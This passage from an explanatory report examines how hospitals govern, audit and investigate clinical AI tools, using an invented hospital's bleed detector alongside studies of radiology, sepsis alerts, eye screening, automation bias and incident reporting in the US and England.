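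5. **Voluntary, blinded reporting.** It shares AI safety events with an independent body, without identifying itself or the patient.
6. **Risk and bias assessment.** It finds out whether the training data were suitable and whether the tool works for the patients it serves.
7. **Education and training.** Staff learn to use each tool in their own role, and know where to find its documentation.

The voluntary certification programme began in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas: governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring of safety and performance, and transparency and training. The programme assesses the organisation and does not certify individual tools, so Eastbrook could be certified and still have a poor bleed detector, though it should discover the problem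 if it monitors its tools as the standards expect. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced that it was the first to be certified.

Critics can fairly object that this rewards paperwork, since documents don't show what staff do in practice. According to DHInsights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026), reviewers may look for written policies on permitted uses and a solid plan for dealing with bias.

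Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen raise a different objection in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. They argue that many hospitals may be unable to follow the underlying guidance, since nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds and may lack the expertise and money for an independent check for bias. They also question why thousands of hospitals should repeat the same work. State boards license doctors, so hospitals don't have to examine every doctor's competence from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI. CHAI has proposed private laboratories that would test tools for everyone. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and the concern is that an industry-heavy coalition could favour dominant vendors and effectively become a regulator.

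Two Joint Commission executives told Healthcare Dive that they had asked organisations how much work certification would involve, and had changed the standards in response. An early version set stricter rules about who should sit on the governance body. They dropped these after considering small hospitals, where one executive said the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. CHAI has published playbooks to help hospitals meet the standards, and offers health centres free worksheets and checklists.

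Giving hospitals more freedom to define good governance is a reasonable answer to the objection about small hospitals, but it makes the objection about paperwork harder to answer, because an outsider can infer less from each hospital's certificate. A checklist also doesn't help a rural hospital that sees too few bleeds to test a tool. Shared testing would help, though each hospital would still have to examine its own scanners, screens and staffing.

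Hospitals may still feel pressure to take part. The Joint Commission has not made the guidance a condition of accreditation. Palmieri and colleagues, who describe accreditation as a precondition for billing insurers, nonetheless expect the guidance to influence liability. A physician could cite it to argue that testing was the hospital's job. *AI Governance in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson, suggests that a hospital could use its certification as evidence of responsible practice. A patient's lawyer could use the hospital's certification file against it if the file contained a monitoring plan that nobody had carried out.

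### The English safety case

England requires a document that covers the particular system in the setting where staff will use it. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), a standard known as DCB0160, requires organisations to manage the clinical risks of the health software they deploy, including medical devices. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to the software's makers.

The central document is the clinical safety case, which *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a technology is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The method came from the nuclear industry. Complying with a technical standard isn't enough, because the hospital has to show that it has understood and dealt with the relevant risks.

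A named clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician, leads the work. The team records each hazard in a log and summarises the safety argument in a report, which top management approves, according to 8fold Governance's *What is DCB0160*. The hospital can request the maker's safety case, which lists any risks the maker has left the hospital to control, according to an NHS guide to digital regulations. If Eastbrook were in England, its hazard log should contain an entry like "emergency physician treats a missing marker as a normal scan". Beside it, the team would have to write what prevents this mistake and how they know the safeguard works. An American committee could address every heading in the Joint Commission's guidance without writing that explanation.

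In practice, most of the safety cases don't exist. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to NHS organisations across England. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that 178 of them gave usable data on 14,747 deployments of digital technology. About 70 percent had no documented safety assurance, and the median organisation had full documentation for 25.6 percent of its deployments. The figures cover digital technology in general, so compliance for AI tools could be better or worse.

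Staffing is part of the reason. A follow-up analysis, summarised in EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation*, found an average of 1.1 full-time safety officers per organisation, a figure that overstates their capacity because many also do clinical work. The organisations in the first study had about 83 deployments each. The researchers also blamed weak governance, poor assurance processes and confusion about which technologies need assessment. According to BMJ Group (2026), they want regulators to enforce the standards and a central body to do part of the assessment while hospitals manage local risks.

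According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the law requires organisations only to "have regard to" the current standards. Parliament has since created a power to require compliance, and future versions of the standards will probably be mandatory under it. Focus groups for the review concluded that enforcement is insufficient and that the standards do not adequately cover AI. The consultation closed in September 2026.

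The English method is better suited to finding the hazard at Eastbrook, because it requires a clinician to think through one tool in one department. But a hospital with one part-time safety officer cannot do that for 80 systems, so it would need to start with those that could do the most harm.

### Signs of a committee that approves without checking

An examiner can learn a good deal from a committee's files before speaking to any of its members. These signs should prompt closer questions:

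- The only accuracy figures are the vendor's, or the local test has a later date than the approval.
- Nobody set a pass mark before the test, so any result could count as a success.
- Every tool has the same risk rating.
- The committee attached conditions to its approval, but no record shows that anyone met them.
- The sponsor who asked for the tool also judged the results.
- The inventory contains only tools that someone asked to buy, and none that arrived through a software update.

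According to the council's guide, many organisations discover AI features in medical devices and record systems that vendors switched on without any AI-specific review. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes the same gap. It also reports that health systems have committees and validation studies for new tools but are much less sure who checks a tool 18 months after launch.

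A committee that has approved every proposal is suspicious only if it has reviewed many. A careful committee that rejected or sent back one proposal in ten would still approve ten in a row about 35 percent of the time, but 40 in a row only about 1.5 percent of the time. Even a long run of approvals may be innocent, because staff may drop weak proposals before the meeting. The examiner should ask to see some of the dropped proposals.

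Another test is to ask the committee what result would make it switch off a tool that has been live for over a year. At Eastbrook, the members should be able to state the minimum acceptable sensitivity, who measures the tool's sensitivity and when they last did so. If they have to ask the vendor, they are relying on the company that a bad result would hurt most.

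## Observing how staff use the tool in daily work

Staff may use the red marker for a purpose other than the one Eastbrook's committee approved. For example, an emergency physician might glance at the worklist, see no red marker and send the patient home. Somebody has to be in the department to find this out, because neither the policy nor the logs can show it.

### Following a scan through the night

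An observer following a scan should write down where the tool's output appears, who sees it first, what that person is doing at the time, how they check the output, what they record and whom they call. The notes are most useful alongside the logs for the same scan, as in this invented case from Eastbrook.

| Time | What the observer sees | What the logs hold |
|---|---|---|
| 02:43 | The marker appears on the emergency department's screen while the physician is stitching a wound in another room | Flag issued |
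| 02:49 | A nurse notices the marker and goes to tell her | Nothing |
| 02:51 | The physician scrolls through the scan and isn't sure what she sees | Scan open for 50 seconds |
| 02:53 | She phones the remote reading service | A call, without its content |
| 02:58 | The remote radiologist opens the scan | Scan opened |
| 03:06 | The radiologist phones back to report a small bleed | A second call |
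| 03:12 | The radiologist signs the report | Report signed |

The observer knows that the radiologist was responding to a phone call, although in the logs she appears to have responded to the flag in 15 minutes. The observer also knows that six of those minutes passed because nobody in the emergency department was assigned to watch the screen. Reminding radiologists to check their worklist would therefore not have helped this patient.

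Observers should pay at least as much attention to unmarked scans as to flagged ones. Eastbrook has about 25 unmarked scans a day, so an observer would see around eight in an eight-hour shift, and on average less than one flagged scan. She should note whether the physician looks for the marker before deciding anything, whether anyone tells the patient that "nothing has come up", and whether the patient stays until the radiologist reports. She should also ask what the screen shows when the tool fails to process a scan, perhaps because the patient moved. If it shows no marker, the physician can't tell a scan the tool found clear from one it never analysed.

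### Three radiology departments in one hospital

The most detailed study of this kind is *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, by Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022). Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours in a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside, where they watched 40 radiologists, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. Three departments each had an AI tool that gave results without reasons, and in all three the radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the result. In most of the cases the researchers saw, the tool's result differed from the radiologist's opinion.

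| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CT, in thin slices the reader can scroll through and adjust | Mammograms, with four flat and four three-dimensional views | One X-ray of the hand |
| Tool's output | A circle around each suspected nodule | Shapes over suspicious areas | An age in years and months, already entered in the draft report |
| Pace | High workload | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight of these among 40 to 50 other cases |
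| Usual response to disagreement | Examine the marked spot, and often change the diagnosis | Glance at the marked spot and dismiss it | Look at the same X-ray again and keep the first opinion |

The lung radiologists zoomed in on each circle the tool had drawn, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One found that the tool had marked three spots he had passed over, and he rejected one and added the other two to his report. When the AI results would not load for another radiologist, she messaged the technician, then phoned, and put the case aside while she waited. Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of examination "AI interrogation", and they found it only in the lung department.

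Attitudes don't explain the difference, because all three departments viewed AI favourably. Senior and junior radiologists also used the tools in similar ways. The researchers suggest that radiologists will examine a result if the tool can settle something they are unsure about, they have the time, and their other images give them something to examine. This is plausible, but the lung department had the advantage in nearly all of these conditions, so a comparison of three departments can't show which mattered most.

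The lung radiologists' greater use of the results also doesn't prove that they made better diagnoses. The study had no long-term information about the patients, and a breast radiologist who dismisses a tool that marks every harmless calcification may be right to do so. The researchers describe unexamined use as close to automation. That fits a radiologist who accepts a result without thinking, but one who ignores it is working without the tool. Radiologists also disagree with tools because they interpret an anomaly partly through what they know about the patient, according to *Invisible to Machines* (Anichini, Natali and Cabitza, 2024), a study of two detection tools in clinical radiology.

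The bone-age tool also shows that an audit can miss disagreements that matter to staff. In published tests, it had matched radiologists' classification of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95 percent of cases. At Urbanside, its age estimate roughly agreed with the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. These results are compatible because two estimates can be a year apart and still fall in the normal range. The radiologists, who work in whole years, could not see how the tool arrived at "11 years 8 months", and they rarely used its answer.

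Eastbrook's radiologists have the kind of images that made examination possible in the lung department. But the tool marks the whole scan, so they have no particular spot to examine, and they see the mark before they have formed an opinion. If the vendor can show where the tool detected blood, the hospital should probably ask for that before it pays for more training.

### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch usable

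At Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, the physicians who had to act on an AI warning never saw the software. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch, a system that estimated every hour how likely each emergency patient was to develop sepsis. A nurse from the rapid response team, which normally goes to patients who suddenly get worse, watched the results on a tablet and phoned the emergency physician when a patient's score passed 60 percent. The nurse had to speak with the physician before moving the patient to the list for treatment or the list of those who didn't need it.

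At that threshold, about one warning in five was correct, so a nurse would make roughly four unnecessary calls for every necessary one. Physicians wanted to know why the system had picked a patient. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm". She also says some doctors were indifferent to the warnings or suspicious of them.

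The nurses began to open the patient's record before phoning a physician, so that they could describe the whole case and answer questions. The tool's designers had not planned this step. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call it "repair work" because the nurses were restoring the usual relations with physicians that the software had disturbed. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that the nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules and asked physicians how they were to judge their mood. According to MIT, whose researcher Kellogg has studied the project, the physicians had felt overridden, and the nurses responded by protecting the physicians' autonomy.

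A log of the tablet would record the warning and the physician's decision, but not the nurse's work reading records in between. If reading a record takes five minutes, a nurse spends 25 minutes reading for every correct warning. A hospital that bought the software and copied the written procedure would set aside no staff time for this reading, and a manager who timed the gap between warning and call might treat the gap as a delay and try to eliminate it.

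Sendak and colleagues also report that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and then adjusted, so an observer who visits only in the first month could misjudge how staff use it in the second year. The Duke publications provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated studies would. Sendak and colleagues built the system, although an independently funded anthropologist did the fieldwork, conducting 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The same anthropologist had published an earlier account (Elish 2018), and Sandhu (2020) interviewed 15 physicians and nurses who took part in the same project.

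### Eye screening in Thailand

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited 11 Thai clinics regularly over eight months, watching and interviewing nurses who used Google's software to screen for diabetic eye disease. Poor lighting and slow connections were the obvious problems, but the harm to patients came from the rule for handling images the software rejected. It rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade, and the study's original protocol sent every patient with a rejected image to an eye specialist. Some of those patients would have missed work and travelled a long way because the room was too dim for a clear image. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* also mentions rescheduled appointments.

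Nurses sometimes disagreed when the tool rejected an image, because they could see enough in it to judge it themselves. Beede, the lead researcher, explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that after watching this happen, the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone made a referral. She also reports that nurses could identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner. She worked for Google, so her criticisms are more persuasive than her praise.

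The later study *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients in the Thai national programme and found the software 94.7 percent accurate. Specialists reviewed every image as a safeguard. The study is good evidence that the software can work in ordinary clinics, but a clinic that dropped the specialists' review would be following a different routine with less protection for patients.

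### What has changed since these studies

The fieldwork in Urbanside, Duke and Thailand dates from before the pandemic. The hospital or clinic had chosen each tool, which gave one kind of result for every patient in its group. Clinicians now also ask general chatbots questions whenever they like. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. Eight used AI daily and seven used it several times a week, mostly through free applications on their own devices. Seven of the 17 said their practice had no AI built into its systems. An examiner who relied on the inventory or logs at those practices would find no record of AI use.

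People also check the tool's output differently now. A lung radiologist could zoom in on a circled area, but a trainee with a list of possible diagnoses has to compare it with guidelines, follow up its sources or question the chatbot again. One trainee pointed out that noticing a mistake takes some prior knowledge. Checking is therefore weakest on the questions where a doctor most wants help.

When software drafts text, the person checking it works as an editor. Strong and colleagues describe long-term fieldwork with hospital documentation specialists, who treated AI-suggested billing codes as a "rough draft" to correct and remained fully responsible for the codes. Unlike the Urbanside tools, many newer tools also explain their results, but the explanations do not always help. In the same review, 38 of 53 studies reported that explanations improved understanding or accuracy, but 22 found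 that some formats added mental effort or led people to rely on the tool too much.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was still listening to an ambulance crew's report when a sepsis flag appeared. The charge nurse told him to take the patient to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. The flag therefore reached Hart as an order from a senior colleague, which is harder to question than a warning on a screen. This is one nurse's recollection of an event some years ago, but observers can look for the same pattern in daily work.

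Recent research covers what clinicians think more than what they do. The new studies from Germany, England and Jordan are based on interviews, and nobody has yet published a chatbot study that compares departments over as long a period as the Urbanside study did.

### What clinicians say about responsibility

Clinicians in very different health systems give similar accounts of who is responsible for decisions made with AI. Of the 17 German trainees, 14 said that the decision remains with the physician. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, spoke to 40 people in one NHS trust in the English Midlands. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients, yet relied on AI output and wondered who would be responsible if the AI malfunctioned. Of the 28 clinicians, 17 were scientists or laboratory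 technicians, six were doctors and two were nurses, so the study provides little evidence about work on the ward.

Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, found that 22 health professionals would trust AI on certain conditions, including local testing and clear accountability. Some had never used such a tool and were describing what they expected to do. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, gave each of 68 German clinicians one of three written cases and found no significant difference in responsibility ratings between the cases. With about 23 people per case, the study could have detected only a large difference.

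Doctors who say "I make the decision" may not check the tool's output. Seven of the German trainees warned that doctors may accept plausible answers uncritically, and five of those seven were among the 14 who said that the physician decides. Three admitted that AI had strongly influenced them, or nearly had. Nine used it to confirm an opinion they had already formed, sometimes because they had no colleague to ask. One said, "In the hospital you just call the senior physician." Eastbrook's emergency physician at three in the morning is in a similar position.

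At Urbanside it is possible to compare such statements with behaviour, and they conflict in several places:

- **Looking closely.** A lung radiologist said she knew of no colleague who looked less closely because of AI, since "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". The observers did see careful first readings in all three departments. But in the breast department the review of the AI's result was perfunctory, so the statement holds for the patient's images and fails for the tool's output.
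- **Enthusiasm.** The children's radiologists thought that bone age was an ideal task for a computer and were eager to take part in a study of the tool. They then rarely used its results.
- **Trust in test results.** A leader of AI research at the hospital believed that users need no explanations if a tool performs well. All three tools had good published results, and radiologists in every department were still troubled by answers they couldn't explain.

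An examiner at Eastbrook should therefore treat a statement about responsibility as evidence of what staff believe they owe the patient, and look for other evidence that they check the tool's output.

### Automation bias, alert fatigue and loss of skill

Experiments can measure automation bias because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced group graded about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82 to 46 percent, so experience gave some protection but did not prevent the bias.

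Training doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received sound chatbot advice scored 85 percent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73 percent for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. No patient depended on the answers in either experiment. People might take more care in a clinic, but they would also have less time.

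At Eastbrook, daily experience encourages physicians to trust that an unmarked scan shows no bleed, because only about one in 308 does. If a physician's patients have 300 unmarked scans a year, roughly one will show a bleed that the tool missed, and she might never hear about it if the radiologist finds it after her shift. The hundreds of other scans would seem to confirm that trust.

Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, because people who receive too many useless warnings stop responding to the useful ones. Before Sepsis Watch, Duke used a pop-up that could appear more than 100 times a day for a single high-risk patient. Staff cancelled 86 percent of the notifications. The figure is old, and some cancellations were probably sensible responses to repeated warnings about patients already under treatment. Still, the high cancellation rate led the Duke team to have a nurse screen the warnings.

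Two flags a day would be unlikely to tire anyone at Eastbrook. But a remote radiologist covering 20 such hospitals would see about 14 in an eight-hour shift, nine of them false. The same tool could therefore make the night radiologist too dismissive of flags and the emergency physician too reassured when there is no flag. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises an editorial in which Topol and Rajpurkar describe radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence" and propose giving AI and radiologists separate tasks.

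Loss of skill is the slowest of these threats and the hardest to prove. The best-known evidence is a study from Poland, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel by camera. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with the software and some without. The researchers compared those done without it in the three months after it arrived with colonoscopies from the three months before.

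The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a kind that can become cancer. It fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

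Critics have objected that something else may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have found less. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The study's own figures support the critics to some extent. In examinations that used the software, the detection rate was 25.3 percent, below the rate before anyone had it. That difference is small enough to be chance, but one would expect a rise if the software helps at all.

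The doctors may have lost the habit of searching rather than the ability, much as drivers stop noticing road signs when a navigation system tells them where to turn. A habit might return within days of switching the software off. Eastbrook could test for either loss by having its radiologists read a set of old scans without the marker every year. A fall in their scores would be a warning whatever the cause, because they will have to read without the tool whenever it breaks down.

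### Signs that checking has become nominal

Checking is nominal when people go through the motions without any real chance of catching an error. No single sign proves it.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to look at next |
|---|---|---|
| Staff almost never override the tool | The tool is almost always right | The share of wrong outputs in the last audit |
| A doctor signs AI-drafted notes within seconds | She read them in another window and signs in batches | Mistakes that remain in signed notes |
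| Final reports match the tool's draft exactly | The drafts were good | The same comparison for drafts known to be wrong |
| Nobody remembers disagreeing with the tool | Each person sees few outputs | One logged disagreement, discussed with the person involved |
| Nobody notices when the tool stops working | No output was due | The usual gap between outputs |

An override rate is hard to interpret without the tool's error rate. Only 36 percent of flags at Eastbrook are correct, so if a radiologist there accepted ten in a row, the chance that all ten were correct would be about 1 in 27,000. With a tool that is right 95 percent of the time, ten outputs in a row would all be correct in about 60 percent of cases, so accepting them all would not be unusual.

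Speed has to be interpreted with the same care. A 300-word note takes more than a minute to read, so a doctor who signs one five seconds after opening it did not read it then, but may have read it earlier. Quick reading can also be careful. Urbanside's breast radiologists averaged under three minutes a patient, and the observers still saw them examine the images thoroughly.

Some signs of use are falsely reassuring. Every radiologist at Urbanside opened the AI's results, so a log of clicks would have shown full use in all three departments, even though two of them made almost no use of the results.

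An outage can show whether staff look at the tool's results, as it did when the radiologist phoned about her missing ones. At Eastbrook, about half of all eight-hour shifts pass without a flag when the tool is working, so staff can't be blamed for missing a one-night outage. But only about one in 500 three-day periods would pass without a flag by chance. If nobody has asked by then, staff probably either aren't looking at the marker or take its absence as good news.

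The most informative check uses the scans that radiologists have reread without the marker, because these show which flags were wrong. The examiner can then count how often staff accepted correct flags and how often they accepted false ones. Suppose one radiologist, over a year's 755 flags, accepts 85 percent of the correct ones and 5 percent of the false ones. A second radiologist hardly looks and rejects two flags in three at random. Both override about 66 percent of the flags, but the first has rejected about 40 real bleeds and the second about 180.

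## Reporting and investigating errors

When a radiologist misses a bleed, the hospital needs someone to report the miss and someone to investigate how it happened, because override counts don't show the cause of a particular error.

A report can also expose a fault before it harms anyone. In an example from Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025), a nurse noticed at about 10 p.m. that her pager was receiving no heart-monitor alarms. She sent test pages to the other nurses on her unit, and none arrived. Pagers had failed across the hospital, but no other unit had noticed. Engineers fixed the system by half past midnight. A bleed detector that stopped sending markers would also give staff no signal that it had failed.

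### Where to report an error

| Where | Who must report | Who may report | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital event system | Staff, if hospital policy requires it | Any member of staff | Errors and near misses |
| FDA device reports | Makers, importers and hospitals | Clinicians and patients | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
| Patient safety organisation | Nobody | Hospitals and other providers | Errors, near misses and the hospital's own analysis |
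| Malpractice insurer | The insured doctor or hospital, under the policy | Nobody else | Claims, and often events likely to lead to one |
| English national system | NHS providers, for some deaths and severe harm | Staff, patients and the public | Events that harmed or could have harmed a patient |

Some US states also impose their own reporting duties. Pennsylvania's hospitals must report events that cause or could cause harm, and the state received more than 300,000 reports in 2024.

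The FDA's rules apply only to devices. A hospital must tell both the agency and the maker within ten working days if a device may have contributed to a death. It must report a serious injury only to the maker, and doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The maker must report a malfunction, usually within 30 days, if a recurrence would probably cause death or serious injury. User error counts as a possible cause, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Eastbrook might therefore have to report an injury even if the tool worked as designed and a physician misunderstood a missing marker.

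Patient safety organisations collect reports from many hospitals and look for common causes. The non-profit ECRI runs one of the largest, which has gathered more than 8 million reports. In August 2026 ECRI opened a separate, confidential channel for errors involving AI, including those that staff catch in time. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found.

In England, NHS providers must connect to the national system, but most recording is voluntary, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*. Problems with devices can also be reported to the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, through its Yellow Card scheme. Many clinicians don't know that the scheme covers AI devices, according to *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary of evidence to a national commission. In September 2026 the commission recommended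 improving the scheme and having makers report more regularly on how their devices perform, HTN reported. The government has not yet responded.

### What the counts show

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to 943 FDA reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Only two reports fell under the product code for radiology triage software, which covers tools like Eastbrook's. Such tools fail more often than these reports show, since Eastbrook's detector alone misses 30 bleeds a year.

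Other researchers have used different device lists and periods, so their totals differ. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted over 1,460 reports from 2015 to 2024. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, which involved 36 of the 691 devices it examined. In all three studies, 91 to 94 percent of the reports were classed as malfunctions.

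Many reports are too incomplete to explain what happened. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73 percent omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 percent for devices in general. A report's category can also mislead, as in two reports that recorded deaths but whose descriptions did not link the death to the device.

A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. Reuters, in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined a navigation system for sinus surgery that drew eight reports in its first three years or so. After the maker added AI, the FDA received at least 100 more in about four years, with at least ten patients injured. The increase deserves investigation, but more surgeons may have been using the system, and the FDA can receive several reports of one event. The system's current owner says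 the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong. Reuters found 1,401 reports on AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, at least 115 of which mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

AI appears even less often in hospital reports. For *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, Matthew Taylor (2025) searched Pennsylvania's database and found very few reports in which AI had caused or contributed to an event. In most of his limited sample, AI had been used to prevent or detect a problem, for example by finding something on a scan that a person had missed. That could be a good sign for AI, but people are also more likely to mention a tool when it catches an error than when it misses one and nobody notices.

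### Why staff report so few AI errors

Staff often don't know that a tool was involved. When ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31 percent said they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision, but this figure doesn't measure how often tools fail. Hospitals may not know when a tool was involved either. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025), an NHS trust, declined a request for details of its AI systems partly because many of the staff who run them might not have recorded them as AI in a searchable form.

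Clinicians can report only the errors they notice. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, described simulations in which physicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients. When a draft contained an error, 75 percent of the physicians missed it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

Many reporting forms have no field for AI, which adds to the problem. The device-problem codes used in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* put ordinary programs and AI systems in one software category. English trusts can add a field to their local forms, but the national system doesn't receive what is entered there, as NHS England's *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service* explains. Claims files have a similar gap. When someone asked NHS Resolution for claims caused by software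 or AI, it listed the request under equipment malfunction, lack of facilities or equipment, and problems with medical records. A claim over a missed bleed might not fit any of these categories.

MedStar has added a way to flag AI on its event form, and Duke Health is introducing one. Ratwani calls this a "weak solution" because staff may blame something else for the error. He is probably right, since the flag depends on the reporter knowing that AI was involved. Eastbrook's event system could instead attach the detector's result and version to every report about a head CT, whether or not the reporter mentions AI.

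A tool's missed finding also looks like a human error. If the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the obvious label is "delayed diagnosis". If only the tool misses it, the radiologist reports the bleed and has no reason to file an incident report. Babic and colleagues point out that one wrong answer from a probabilistic tool may not be a malfunction. Even if the tool's sensitivity fell, each extra miss could look like an ordinary one, so incident reports can't replace the performance audit.

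### Reconstructing one missed bleed

Suppose a 71-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner falls at home and comes to Eastbrook at night with a headache and a broken wrist. Her scan shows a thin bleed. The investigator assembles this timeline.

| Time | Event | Record | Held by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:12 | Scan finishes | Image archive | Eastbrook |
| 01:15 | Tool receives the scan | Processing log | Vendor |
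| 01:19 | Tool detects a suspected bleed | Processing log, with score and version | Vendor |
| 01:31 | Remote radiologist opens the scan | Viewer log | Night contractor |
| 01:37 | Her signed report of a normal scan arrives | Patient record | Eastbrook |
| 01:44 | Red marker appears | Worklist log | Eastbrook |
| 01:52 | Emergency physician opens the marked scan and reads the report | Viewer log | Eastbrook |
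| 02:05 | Nurse gives a dose of the blood thinner | Medication record | Eastbrook |
| 07:30 | Nurse finds the patient drowsy and confused | Nursing notes | Eastbrook |
| 08:10 | A second scan shows a large bleed, and the day radiologist finds the small one on the first scan | Second report | Eastbrook |

The marker reached Eastbrook's worklist seven minutes after the radiologist's report. An investigator who compared only the tool's result with the report would miss this and conclude that she had overruled a correct flag. The order of events holds even if the contractor's clock is wrong, provided that Eastbrook's own systems agree on the time. The investigator should still ask whether the contractor's software had shown her the flag separately.

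The marker appeared 25 minutes after the tool produced its result, and Eastbrook's records don't show why. The vendor's log should show when its server sent the result, whether Eastbrook's system acknowledged it, and whether the server had to resend it. The vendor can also check whether other hospitals received late markers that night. Eastbrook should ask for these records at once, before the vendor deletes them. If the contract doesn't give Eastbrook access to them, it will depend on the vendor's goodwill.

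Outsiders who can't investigate an error themselves have to accept the company's account of it. Medtronic, for example, reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. It told Reuters that the monitors had missed only one such event, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

The logs can't show why the emergency physician let the dose go ahead after seeing both a red marker and a normal report, so the investigator interviews her. She says she assumed the radiologist had seen the marker and dismissed it. On most nights that would be sensible, because most flags are false and most markers arrive before the report. Eastbrook's policy has no rule for a marker that arrives afterwards.

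The investigator should then search the year's 755 flags for other late markers. If there were 40, then at the tool's usual rate about 14 would point to real bleeds. Radiologists may have found most of those bleeds without help, but someone should check every late-marked scan they reported as normal.

### How the purpose of an inquiry changes its findings

A safety review of this case would look for causes in the system. It would probably identify the slow connection and the missing rule, and recommend that someone phone the radiologist whenever a marker contradicts a signed report. The NHS framework for responding to incidents also aims at learning and improvement, according to *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, published by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). HSSIB investigates safety problems across England and does not assign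 blame or liability. Such a review can be too gentle on individuals. Once reviewers have found a faulty connection, they may never ask whether a competent radiologist should have seen the bleed without a marker, or how many other bleeds this radiologist has missed.

That would be the central issue in a malpractice claim. The patient's lawyer would try to prove that the radiologist or the emergency physician fell below the standard of care, and that stopping the 02:05 dose would have prevented the injury. The late marker would help the radiologist's defense, but it would also give the lawyer a reason to sue the hospital and the vendor. The claim concerns one patient, so nobody involved has to look for the other late markers. If the parties settle, the case can end without anyone explaining the 25 minutes.

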